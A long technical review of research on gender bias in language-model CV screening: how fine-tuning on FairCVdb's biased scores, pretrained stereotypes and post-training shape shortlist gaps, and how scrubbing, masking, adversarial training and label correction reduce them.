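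With that rank, *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) trained 6.8 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.08%. That is still about 29 times as many as in the scoring network that learned the gender penalty from BERT's embeddings, so the small number of weights LoRA trains is unlikely to prevent a model from learning such a penalty.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether LoRA is less fair than full fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared the two on models with 86 million to 7 billion weights, in tasks such as hate-speech detection and translation. It found no consistent disadvantage for LoRA, and the rank made little difference. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that lower ranks preserved more of the original model's toxic behaviour and widened the accuracy gap between majority and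 minority groups.

If low-rank training does preserve more of the original model, the model's existing preferences matter more, and these may conflict with the recruiter's. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models making hiring decisions tended to improve outcomes for historically marginalised groups. For race, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while the newer models each showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. A model that initially favours women might need a larger number of biased examples before it penalises them.

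Fine-tuning can also leave traces outside the task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained three small language models on narrow topics, such as baking cakes, and detected the topic in their internal activations after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The traces were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. Training on a hiring archive might leave similar traces, but their presence alone would not show that they affect the model's other decisions.

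No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a generative language model on hiring scores with a known gender penalty. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, fine-tuned a generative model for recruitment, but they trained it to rewrite job advertisements so that a recommendation system would match the ads with more diverse candidates. The two hiring studies from 2026 tested how existing models treat applicants, without training the models on an employer's past scores.

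FairCVdb already contains the paired scores that such an experiment needs. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same model on the unbiased and the gender-biased scores, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and compare them with a frozen version. Scrubbed biographies would be the most informative, because fine-tuning has the most room to increase the bias there. Repeating each run would also be practical with LoRA, since *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* trained Llama in about three hours per run on a single graphics card, with three random seeds.

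An experiment that trains a language model on gender-biased scores should report results for men and women separately. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 3B to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 60.0% to 60.7%, but the F1 score for women fell from 37.2% to 19.9%. That score combines the share of women the model correctly identified with the share of its "woman" labels that were correct.

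## Does the bias come from the labels or from the pretrained model?

In the CV-scoring experiments on FairCVdb, the penalty against women comes from the labels, but a scoring network can reproduce it only because the pretrained model's embeddings reveal gender. A model may also learn stereotypes during pretraining, such as an association between men and surgery, that affect its judgements before it is trained on any employer's scores. These stereotypes matter most when an employer asks a general-purpose model to assess CVs without first training it on scores.

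Gender information in the embeddings multiplies the effect of the labels, as the earlier formula showed, so the gap can't be split into fixed percentages for the labels and the pretrained model. Researchers can only measure how much the gap changes when they change only one of them.

### Changing the labels or the encoder

The 2025 experiment by Peña and colleagues varied both the labels and the pretrained model, combining unbiased and gender-biased scores with two frozen encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. With both encoders, the biased scores lowered women's share of the shortlist by about 20 percentage points. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised women's share by only 0.8 points with unbiased scores and 2.4 with biased ones, differences that could be due to chance.

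BERT and RoBERTa are similar, so comparing them is a narrow test of the encoder's influence. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared nine encoders and identified gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% from the scrubbed ones. If each accuracy came from a single cue, a model trained with squared error would keep 88% to 98% of the recruiter's penalty with the original text and 24% to 36% with the scrubbed text. The choice of encoder would then matter more after scrubbing, but none of the nine would bring the gap close to zero.

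The networks trained on unbiased scores also show that any stereotypes in BERT and RoBERTa had little effect on the shortlist. A new scoring network starts with no learned preference for men or women, and 19,200 correctly scored CVs give it ample evidence that gender doesn't help predict the score. This control is weaker evidence about systems that start from a language model's own judgements or learn from very few labels.

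### The bias transfer hypothesis

According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes that a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this by altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning and checking whether the finished classifier's bias changed.

In their first task, the classifier predicted people's occupations from the scrubbed *Bias in Bios* biographies. The researchers measured RoBERTa's initial stereotypes by comparing the probabilities it gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier correctly predicted the occupation for women and for men in each of the 28 occupations. The table shows how closely the pattern across occupations matched the unaltered model's, with a correlation of 1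 meaning a perfect match.

| Change | Correlation of initial stereotypes | Correlation of gender gaps after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Uniform noise added to the word embeddings | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise added to the word embeddings | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Gender direction removed from the embeddings (strongest setting) | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers of men and women per occupation in the fine-tuning data | Not applicable | 0.94 |

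Without pretraining, the model's initial stereotypes did not resemble RoBERTa's, yet after fine-tuning it had almost the same pattern of gender gaps. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for RoBERTa. Removing the gender direction reduced the initial stereotypes, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in the gaps each source explained. In the unaltered model, the initial stereotypes alone explained 3%. Adding women's share of the biographies in each occupation, a property of the fine-tuning data, raised this to 50%.

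The 3% probably understates the link with pretraining, because the regression treated each of five test sentences as a separate measurement, and single sentences are noisy. Across the 28 occupations, stereotypes and final gaps had a correlation of 0.43, or about 18% of the variation. But the stereotypes and the gaps also both reflect which jobs men and women do. Once the regression included women's share of each occupation, stronger stereotypes in favour of women went with slightly worse recognition of women, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

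Pretraining mattered more in the second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", the researchers measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned the term. RoBERTa's initial negative associations with the terms explained 7% of the variation in this rate. Adding the share of each term's mentions that were toxic in the fine-tuning data raised the figure to 29%, though the initial associations still had an effect of their own.

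When the researchers deleted every comment containing these terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (correlation 0.93), while the model without pretraining lost it (correlation 0.09). Pretrained associations can therefore persist when the fine-tuning data contains nothing to correct them.

The results show that fine-tuning data can outweigh pretrained stereotypes. But the occupation labels were again people's real jobs, so the results don't measure how fully a language model would learn a recruiter's penalty.

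### Later studies

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT and again found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the initial stereotypes. Balancing the numbers of men and women didn't help in their study either. But when they deleted the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she", the gender gap shrank in every occupation. This supports the view that the classifier learned the gaps from gender cues in the biographies.

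Reducing bias before the final fine-tuning sometimes has a lasting effect. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one task with an added objective that reduced bias, then on another task without that objective. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. This method retrained the model, whereas Steed and colleagues mostly edited its embeddings, which may explain the different results.

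Results from newer generative models seem at first to contradict Steed and colleagues. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, where the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. The paper measured each model's gender bias from its raw word probabilities and again when the model was prompted with a question. Across occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher, and at 0.90 or higher when the prompt included 20 to 100 worked examples.

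Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so this result doesn't show that biases would survive training on new labels. The size of the bias can also change even when a high correlation shows that its pattern persists. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked the question directly.

Another study did change the weights and found that pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when only the wording of the options changes. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

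The instruction datasets covered many tasks and did not systematically teach the cognitive biases being measured. A hiring archive does systematically teach the bias in its scores, because it pairs each CV with an example of the judgement the model has to make. The labels should therefore influence a CV scorer much more than general instructions influenced those cognitive biases, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

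### Screening CVs without an employer's labels

When an employer prompts a general-purpose model to screen CVs, the model has no recruiter scores to learn from. Any gender gap must come from its pretraining, the wording of the task, or post-training, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Recent audits do not support the assumption that such models start with a preference for men.

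*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested gender bias in 13 of its 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to call back applicants for real entry-level job postings in the US. The applicants came in 48,048 pairs. Both applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a male name and the other a female name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, called men back 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. These averages come from a minority of pairs. Even GPT-3.5-turbo made the same decision about both applicants about 95% of the time.

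*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* tested 29 models across 177 occupations, using invented profiles that stated the applicant's gender. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, selecting them on average 13% more often than otherwise identical men, which was about the same effect as an extra year of education. The 13% is a relative difference (for example, a selection rate of 22.6% instead of 20%), so it isn't directly comparable with the percentage-point gaps in the other audit.

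The study also compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantage for women grew by 396%, which implies an increase from about 3% to about 13%. Post-training may therefore shape a released model's preference more than the pretraining text does. But the models also barely responded to qualifications before post-training, and the weight they gave to qualifications grew by 235% to 352%. Much of the increase in gender's effect may therefore come from models learning to use the information in a profile.

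*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the opposite direction. The study used 2,484 anonymised CVs and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

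The men's and women's versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and also in descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues mixed the two kinds of cue in 300 CVs and tested four of the models in both roles. Male names, titles and pronouns significantly raised the salary in four of the eight combinations of model and role, and male-coded descriptions did so in all eight, by 1.03% to 2.85%. Some of these descriptions could also suggest different work, so part of the gap may not be a response to gender.

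One reason for the disagreement is that a model can favour women in one decision and men in another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to make several judgements about the same 120 CVs. Women were 14.46% more likely to get the job and were generally rated as more qualified, but five of the seven models offered them less pay on average.

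The task also affects which gender a model favours. GPT-3.5 favoured men in the callback audit, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching jobs and found that GPT-3.5 rated women slightly higher. The two studies used different jobs, application materials and rating scales, and may have used different versions of the model. In the PNAS study of AI-written CVs, the direction of the gap also depended on how many women worked in the occupation.

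*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier research. An audit of 22 models and 70 professions found a preference for women in nearly all of them, while a study of ChatGPT found that its assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions.

### Why a prompted audit can't predict the result of fine-tuning

A prompted audit measures a model's preference before it has learned from an employer's scores, so it can't show whether the employer's recruiters penalised women, or by how much. Two employers could start with the same model and audit result but end up with opposite gender gaps because their recruiters' past scores differ.

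The earlier example with a single gender cue shows how quickly labels can reverse a model's preference. When the cue identifies gender correctly 77% of the time, training with squared error moves the model toward an average gap of 0.029 in men's favour. Suppose the model initially favours women by 0.03, and each update again closes a fifth of the distance to the final gap. After three updates it still favours women by 0.001, and after four it favours men by 0.005. After ten, it favours men by 0.023, compared with 0.029 for a model that started by favouring men by 0.03.

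A large language model would not change this evenly, and its developers might stop training early or limit how far the weights can move, so part of its initial preference could survive. But if the training data contains a consistent penalty against women and the model can detect gender, an initial preference for women does not reliably prevent the model from learning that penalty.

Some developers use only a pretrained model's embeddings and train a new scoring network on them. This discards the part of the model that produced its answers in the audit, along with the initial preference those answers showed. A model that treats Maria and Peter alike when prompted may still represent their CVs differently, and the new network can use that difference to reproduce the recruiter's penalty.

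Most audits also change only explicit cues. Like the swapping tests described earlier, they provide little evidence of how a model fine-tuned on scrubbed CVs would use the cues that remain. The audit is more informative when the employer has few labels or when new applicants differ greatly from those in the archive. In the toxicity experiment, pretrained associations persisted where the fine-tuning data had this kind of gap.

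### How to separate the two sources

Researchers could adapt the crossed design that Itzhak and colleagues used for cognitive biases. To keep other differences small, they could start with three copies of a single model and fine-tune one to favour men, one to favour women and one to treat them alike. They would confirm these preferences with a prompted audit and check that gender is equally easy to identify from all three copies' embeddings. They would then train each copy separately on several sets of labels for the same CVs.

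Researchers could add a third set of scores to FairCVdb's two, applying the same penalty to men instead of women. Training three starting models on each of the three sets, with three random seeds each, would take 27 runs. Repeating them with scrubbed biographies would bring the total to 54.

The following invented results show how to read part of such an experiment. Positive numbers are gaps in men's favour after training.

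| Initial preference | Unbiased labels | Labels that penalise women | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| For women | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| For men | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In this example, changing the labels moves the gap by 0.06 with either starting model, and changing the starting model moves it by 0.02. If the last model had a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.07, changing the labels would move the gap by 0.09 for that starting model and by 0.06 for the other. The initial preference would then make the model learn the penalty more strongly, and a single figure for the effect of the labels would be misleading.

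Training on labels that penalise men tests whether the scores determine the direction of the bias. If they do, the copy with no initial preference should favour women about as much as it favours men when trained on labels that penalise women. A much smaller gap in women's favour could mean that pretraining left a tendency to favour men that the prompted audit missed.

Researchers should also vary the amount of training data, for example from 100 CVs to 1,000 and then to all 19,200. The prompted audit, which uses no labelled CVs, is the starting point. Comparing its gap with the gap at each training size would show how many biased scores a model can be trained on before the audit stops being a useful guide.

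## Can the bias be prevented by hiding gender or correcting the labels?

In experiments on FairCVdb, hiding gender removes most of the penalty that a scoring network would otherwise learn, but some gap usually remains because no method catches every cue. Correcting the labels would address the cause, but to do that accurately, an employer has to know how far its recruiters' scores differ from what the applicants deserved.

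### Removing gender from the text

Scrubbing deletes or neutralises explicit gender cues before the language model processes the CV. In *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, Petkova (2025) deleted first names, titles and pronouns from the FairCVdb biographies. Gendered words for jobs and relatives can contain useful information, so Petkova replaced them with neutral ones, such as "firefighter" for "fireman" and "parent" for "mother". Petkova then used Google Translate to translate each biography into French and back, because translation can remove a writer's style while keeping the meaning.

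Petkova trained one network on the original biographies and another on the treated ones, both with gender-biased scores. The treatment raised women's share of the top 100 from 23% to 44% and lowered the KL divergence from 0.237 to 0.015. Petkova didn't train a network on text that was scrubbed but not translated, so the experiment doesn't show what translation added. With BERT and scrubbing alone, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys got a shortlist with about 42 women out of 100, so translation may have added little.

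The treatment improved the ranking but not the average error against the unbiased scores, which was 0.050 with the original text and 0.049 with the treated text. The earlier formula explains why. A network that reproduces the penalty scores men correctly and women too low by the full penalty, while a network that can't identify gender deducts about half the penalty from everyone. Both have the same average error, but only the first puts women below equally qualified men. These figures also suggest that the penalty in the scores is about 0.10, half of what Ortega and colleagues reported for the first version of the dataset.

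A fixed list of words misses any proxy that its compilers didn't think of. In their 2025 paper, Peña and colleagues therefore used the biased networks themselves to find the words to remove. They used a placeholder to replace the applicants' names and the words that integrated gradients had flagged, then trained new networks on the same biased scores. A retrained network may rely on new proxies, so developers can repeat this cycle, but the paper describes only one round.

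The table compares masking with the paper's other remedy, adversarial training, which leaves the text unchanged. All four networks learned from gender-biased scores, and each shortlisted 500 applicants.

| Language model | Remedy | KL divergence | Women in top 500 | Selection ratio | Men's recall | Women's recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masking | 0.027 | 49.2% | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
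| BERT | Adversarial training | 0.042 | 45.8% | 0.845 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| RoBERTa | Masking | 0.017 | 51.0% | 0.961 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 73.0% |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial training | 0.049 | 45.4% | 0.831 | 83.4% | 76.6% | 80.0% |

Masking almost equalised the selection rates, compared with selection ratios of 0.441 for BERT and 0.493 for RoBERTa without a remedy. It also raised overall recall by three to four points. Recall was still two to three points lower than in the networks trained on unbiased scores, perhaps because some masked words, such as "children", had helped to identify an applicant's sector. This gap is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

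Masking may work less well on new CVs. The paper describes searching for relevant words in a validation set and reports results on a validation set. If these were the same 4,800 CVs, the researchers chose words that suited the CVs they tested on, and other CVs could contain proxies they hadn't masked. The gender signal in real CVs is also more spread out. When Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the 100 most revealing features, gender leakage hardly changed.

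### Removing only names

Some employers hide only applicants' names. The experiment by Mancera, Morales and colleagues (2025) in *PBa-LLM* doesn't isolate the effect of doing this, although it appears to. They used six software tools to find and mask either people's names or locations in the FairCVdb biographies. Networks trained on gender-biased scores then produced shortlists that were 50.6% to 51.0% men, compared with 67.0% and 69.4% without any treatment.

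The researchers had also removed gender information from these networks, using a method from Peña and colleagues, so the shortlists don't show what masking names achieved on its own. Masking locations gave almost the same result as masking names, which suggests that the removal method produced most of the effect.

The paper also reports results for "bias-aware" networks without masking names or locations. Women made up 52.2% of the shortlist with RoBERTa and 51.4% with BERT. Peña and colleagues reported exactly these shares for networks trained on unbiased scores, and none of their results for masking or adversarial training match them. The figures may be a copying error, so they are not reliable evidence that a remedy worked. The shortlists supposedly contained 100 applicants, but a share such as 50.75% is impossible in a list of 100 or 500. Averaging over several lists could produce it,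 though the paper doesn't mention doing so.

Masking only the names in these biographies would probably achieve little, because the pronouns and titles would still reveal gender. It could help more with CVs written in note form, which contain few pronouns.

### Training the network to ignore gender

Adversarial training leaves the text alone and tries to remove gender from the numbers inside the scoring network. The network's first layers, called the encoder, turn the CV into a set of internal numbers, $z$. One set of further layers uses $z$ to predict the score, and another, the adversary, uses it to predict gender. The adversary learns to minimise its own error, $L_{\text{gender}}$, while the encoder learns to minimise

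$$L_{\text{score}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary makes mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with predicting the score.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network makes a prediction, the layer passes $z$ on unchanged. During training, it multiplies the correction signals coming back from the adversary by −1, so they change the encoder in ways that make gender harder to predict instead of easier.

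With biased labels, the two goals conflict because gender helps predict the score. Suppose one number in $z$ tends to be higher for women. In each update, reducing the score error would widen the difference between men and women by 0.04, and reducing the gender error would widen it by 0.30. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reversed gender signal narrows the difference by 0.03, so the difference still grows by 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the difference shrinks by 0.02. If $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder may also discard information about merit that correlates with gender.

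Peña and colleagues used a related method called "learning not to learn", which minimises

$$L_{\text{RMSE}} + \lambda I(g; z)$$

Here $L_{\text{RMSE}}$ is the root mean squared error of the scores, $g$ is gender, and the mutual information $I(g; z)$ measures how much $z$ reveals about gender. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so a small gender classifier estimates it during training. The researchers applied the method to the 300 numbers produced by the first trained layer and set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

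Adversarial training reduced the bias less than masking did, but both selection ratios passed the four-fifths threshold. In a t-SNE map of the BERT-based network, the biographies clustered by sector again, but men's and women's biographies still formed separate groups within each cluster.

Recall was higher with the adversary than with masking. It was also higher than in the networks trained on unbiased scores, which reached 78.2% with BERT and 75.2% with RoBERTa. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender made the network rely more on the other features. But training on unbiased scores doesn't reward using gender either, so this doesn't explain why the adversarial networks did better than the networks trained that way. The adversary may, for example, have also kept the network from fitting accidental patterns in the biographies. Training a network with an adversary on unbiased scores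 would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The BERT-based network still applied a higher standard to women. It shortlisted 271 men and 229 women. Of these, 216 men (about 80%) and 199 women (about 87%) were among the 500 best applicants.

To use an adversary, an employer needs to know the gender of its past applicants, which it may not have recorded. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, that methods of this kind can make a job-ranking system's embeddings gender-neutral but often still fail to make its rankings fair.

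### Scrubbing and adversarial training compared

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested both remedies, separately and together, with nine embedding models. All the scoring networks learned from gender-biased scores, using biographies and competencies but no photographs. The table shows how accurately a separate classifier identified gender from each model's embeddings and the competencies. It also shows the selection ratio for a shortlist of 100.

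| Embedding model | Gender accuracy, original | Gender accuracy, scrubbed | Ratio, original | Ratio, original with adversary | Ratio, scrubbed | Ratio, scrubbed with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% | 0.266 | 0.562 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% | 0.235 | 0.695 | 0.754 | 0.818 |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.724 | 0.754 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
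| MPNet | 99.3% | 77.0% | 0.250 | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.786 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% | 0.299 | 0.562 | 0.724 | 0.754 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4% | 74.9% | 0.316 | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.887 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% | 0.333 | 0.449 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 76.6% | 0.282 | 0.493 | 0.923 | 0.667 |

Averaging the other measures over the nine models gives these results:

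| Biographies | Adversary | KL divergence | Men's recall | Women's recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.227 | 93% | 40% | 67% |
| Original | Yes | 0.092 | 91% | 61% | 76% |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.022 | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.024 | 88% | 69% | 78% |

With the original biographies, adversarial training lowered the divergence and raised women's recall for every embedding model. Scrubbing alone improved fairness more, with a higher selection ratio than adversarial training for all nine models and an average divergence about a quarter as large. If the scores are roughly normal, scrubbing reduced the average gap between men and women from 0.67 to 0.21 standard deviations, so almost a third remained.

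Adding an adversary to scrubbed text had mixed effects on fairness. The divergence fell for four models and rose for five, while the gap between men's and women's recall narrowed for five and widened for four. The recall gap grew from 9 to 25 points with text-embedding-3-small. Average recall improved for eight of the nine models, so the adversary again seems to have helped the networks find good applicants even where it didn't make them fairer.

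Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With about 50 men and 50 women in the true top 100, each person changes a recall figure by about two percentage points. Results can also vary between training runs. In a separate test of predicting applicants' sectors, Mancera and colleagues report two results for the legal sector from the same RoBERTa setup without masking, 0.79 and 0.72.

To choose the training settings, with or without an adversary, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys searched for those that minimised

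$$J_\alpha = \text{MAE} + \alpha D_{\text{KL}}$$

on validation data. MAE is the mean absolute error on the biased scores, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between men's and women's predicted scores, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to fairness. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 5, with 50 trials for each. From the best candidates, they chose the one with the lowest divergence whose error was within a set limit of the error at $\alpha = 0$.

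This selection already favoured fairer networks, so the comparison may understate how much scrubbing or an adversary would help a developer who starts without considering fairness. The limit on extra error was 30% for original biographies and 10% for scrubbed ones, so the networks using original text could give up more accuracy for fairness, but scrubbing still did better.

Even using both remedies together usually left a noticeable gap. Only two of the nine scrubbed networks reached a selection ratio of 0.8 without an adversary, and a different two reached it with an adversary. Peña and colleagues' ratios look better partly because their shortlists had 500 places instead of 100.

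### Why a probe can miss gender that is still in the text

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could still identify gender from scrubbed biographies at least 74.5% of the time. In the 2023 experiment by Peña and colleagues, the best gender probe of a scoring network trained on scrubbed biographies reached only 54.1% accuracy. Both results can be correct because the first classifier predicted gender from the biographies, while the second predicted it from the scoring network's internal values.

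Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their classifier to predict gender from the embeddings and competencies, before any scoring network had discarded information. The 2023 probe examined a layer inside a trained scoring network. By that layer, the network had compressed the biography into a few numbers, using layers trained only to predict scores.

The choice of word vectors doesn't explain the difference. The 2023 network used fastText, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys identified gender from averaged fastText vectors with 74.5% accuracy. The scoring network apparently kept very little information about gender, although it would have helped to predict the biased scores. Its text-processing layer had only 32 units and may not have been able to learn many weak cues from 19,200 examples. A larger network or a different training method might pick them up, so an employer that gets a near-chance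 result from such a probe should repeat the test whenever it retrains or replaces the network.

Occupation may account for part of the leakage, since FairCVdb has equal numbers of men and women in each sector but perhaps not in each occupation. Peña and colleagues describe the occupations in the original collection of biographies as highly imbalanced. If the 6,000 health-care biographies included 2,000 nurses, 90% of them women, then women would make up only 30% of the 4,000 surgeons and physicians. Guessing gender from occupation alone would then be right 77% of the time in that sector.

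FairCVdb records each applicant's occupation, so researchers could check this by testing, for example, whether a classifier can still identify gender among nurses alone. If occupation explains most of the leakage, further scrubbing would be easy in FairCVdb, because occupation affects the unbiased score only through the sector. Replacing both "nurse" and "surgeon" with "health worker" would leave that score unchanged, but a hospital hiring a surgeon would need to keep the distinction.

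### Correcting the labels

Correcting the labels is simple in FairCVdb, because adding the penalty back to every woman's score restores the unbiased scores. A model then has no penalty to learn. A real employer has to estimate the penalty, for instance by comparing the scores of men and women with the same competencies.

That comparison can give the wrong size for the penalty. In the earlier example, where women had hidden strengths worth 0.04, the employer would see a gap of 0.06 instead of the real penalty of 0.10. Adding 0.06 to the women's scores would still leave them 0.04 too low.

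When the labels are acceptances and rejections, the employer can turn some rejections of the disadvantaged group into acceptances, which Lipton and colleagues say the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed. The employer then has to decide which women the recruiters rejected wrongly. The natural choice is the women whose CVs look strongest, but a CV can't show what a recruiter learned in an interview.

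Reweighting keeps every label but changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose an archive contains 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group have strong CVs. Of the applicants with strong CVs, 90% deserve to be accepted, compared with 10% of those with weak CVs. The recruiters judge every man correctly but reject half of the women who deserve acceptance.

| Applicants | Accepted | Rejected |
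|---|---|---|
| Men with strong CVs | 90 | 10 |
| Men with weak CVs | 10 | 90 |
| Women with strong CVs | 45 | 55 |
| Women with weak CVs | 5 | 95 |

A yes-or-no classifier that makes as few errors as possible on this archive rejects every woman, because even women with strong CVs have more rejections than acceptances. *Recovering from Biased Data* gives the weight that corrects this:

$$Z = \frac{1 - p(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-p)}$$

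Here $p$ is the share of men accepted and $\nu$ is the probability that recruiters wrongly reject a woman who deserves acceptance. Both are 0.5 in this example, so $Z$ is 3. If each accepted woman counts three times, the women with strong CVs have 135 acceptances against 55 rejections, and those with weak CVs have 15 against 95. The classifier then accepts the women with strong CVs and rejects the others, as it does for men. If men and women are equally qualified, the employer can work out $\nu$ from their acceptance rates, which here are 50% for men and 25% for women.

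Reweighting can fail when the archive is also missing some applicants. Suppose 100 of 400 women deserve acceptance, but 200 of the other 300 are missing from the archive. If recruiters wrongly reject half of the deserving women, the archive shows 50 acceptances and 150 rejections. This 25% acceptance rate is the same as for equally qualified men, so reweighting makes no correction, even though half of the deserving women have the wrong label.

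### Recovering the right decisions with a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint can make the same correction without an estimate of $\nu$. *Recovering from Biased Data* applies equality of opportunity to the archive's labels, so the classifier must accept the same share of the men labelled as accepted as of the women labelled as accepted. In the table above, 90% of accepted men and 90% of accepted women have strong CVs. A classifier that accepts everyone with a strong CV therefore satisfies the constraint, even though the labels are biased.

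That classifier disagrees with 80 of the archive's labels. A classifier that follows the same rule for men but rejects all women disagrees with only 70, so ordinary training favors it. The constraint rules out this second classifier because it accepts 90% of the men the archive accepted and none of the women the archive accepted. Rejecting everyone would satisfy the constraint but disagree with 150 labels. The correct classifier is therefore the best one the constraint allows.

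The paper proves that this works when the following condition holds, here simplified to an archive with labelling bias but no missing applicants:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

Women's share of the archive is $r$, and $\eta$ is the share of applicants whose CVs give the wrong impression, which is 0.1 in the example. The left side is then 0.35. Correct labels for men have to outweigh the biased labels for women, so the method works best when women are a minority. If women make up at most a third of the archive and $\eta$ is below a quarter, the condition holds for any $\nu$ below 1. If women made up 90% of the archive in the example, the condition would fail, and the classifier with the fewest errors under the constraint would reject everyone.

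The proof also assumes that equal shares of men and women deserve acceptance, that CVs mislead equally often for both, and that each deserving woman has the same chance of being rejected by recruiters. The classifier must know applicants' gender or be able to infer it, and the archive must be large enough that chance does not affect the outcome. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data and types of classifier, if the most accurate classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.

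Stricter constraints can rule out correct decisions. Equalized odds also requires the classifier to accept equal shares of the men and women whom the archive labels as rejected. The correct classifier in the example would violate this constraint because it accepts 10 of the 100 rejected men but 55 of the 150 rejected women, many of whom deserved acceptance. Requiring equal selection rates can fail when successful women are missing from the archive. If half of the men and half of the women originally deserved acceptance, and half of the deserving women are missing, only a third of the remaining women deserve it. Accepting men and women at the same rate then forces the classifier to make mistakes.

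Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also use weights but find them by trial and error. They assume that recruiters' decisions are as close as possible to the correct ones, given a certain amount of bias. It follows that

$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$$

The two $y$ functions give the biased and unbiased probabilities of decision $y$ for CV $x$. The chosen standard of fairness is expressed by $c$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the correction. If the standard is equal acceptance rates and half the applicants are women, $c$ is 1 for accepting a woman, −1 for accepting a man and 0 for any rejection.

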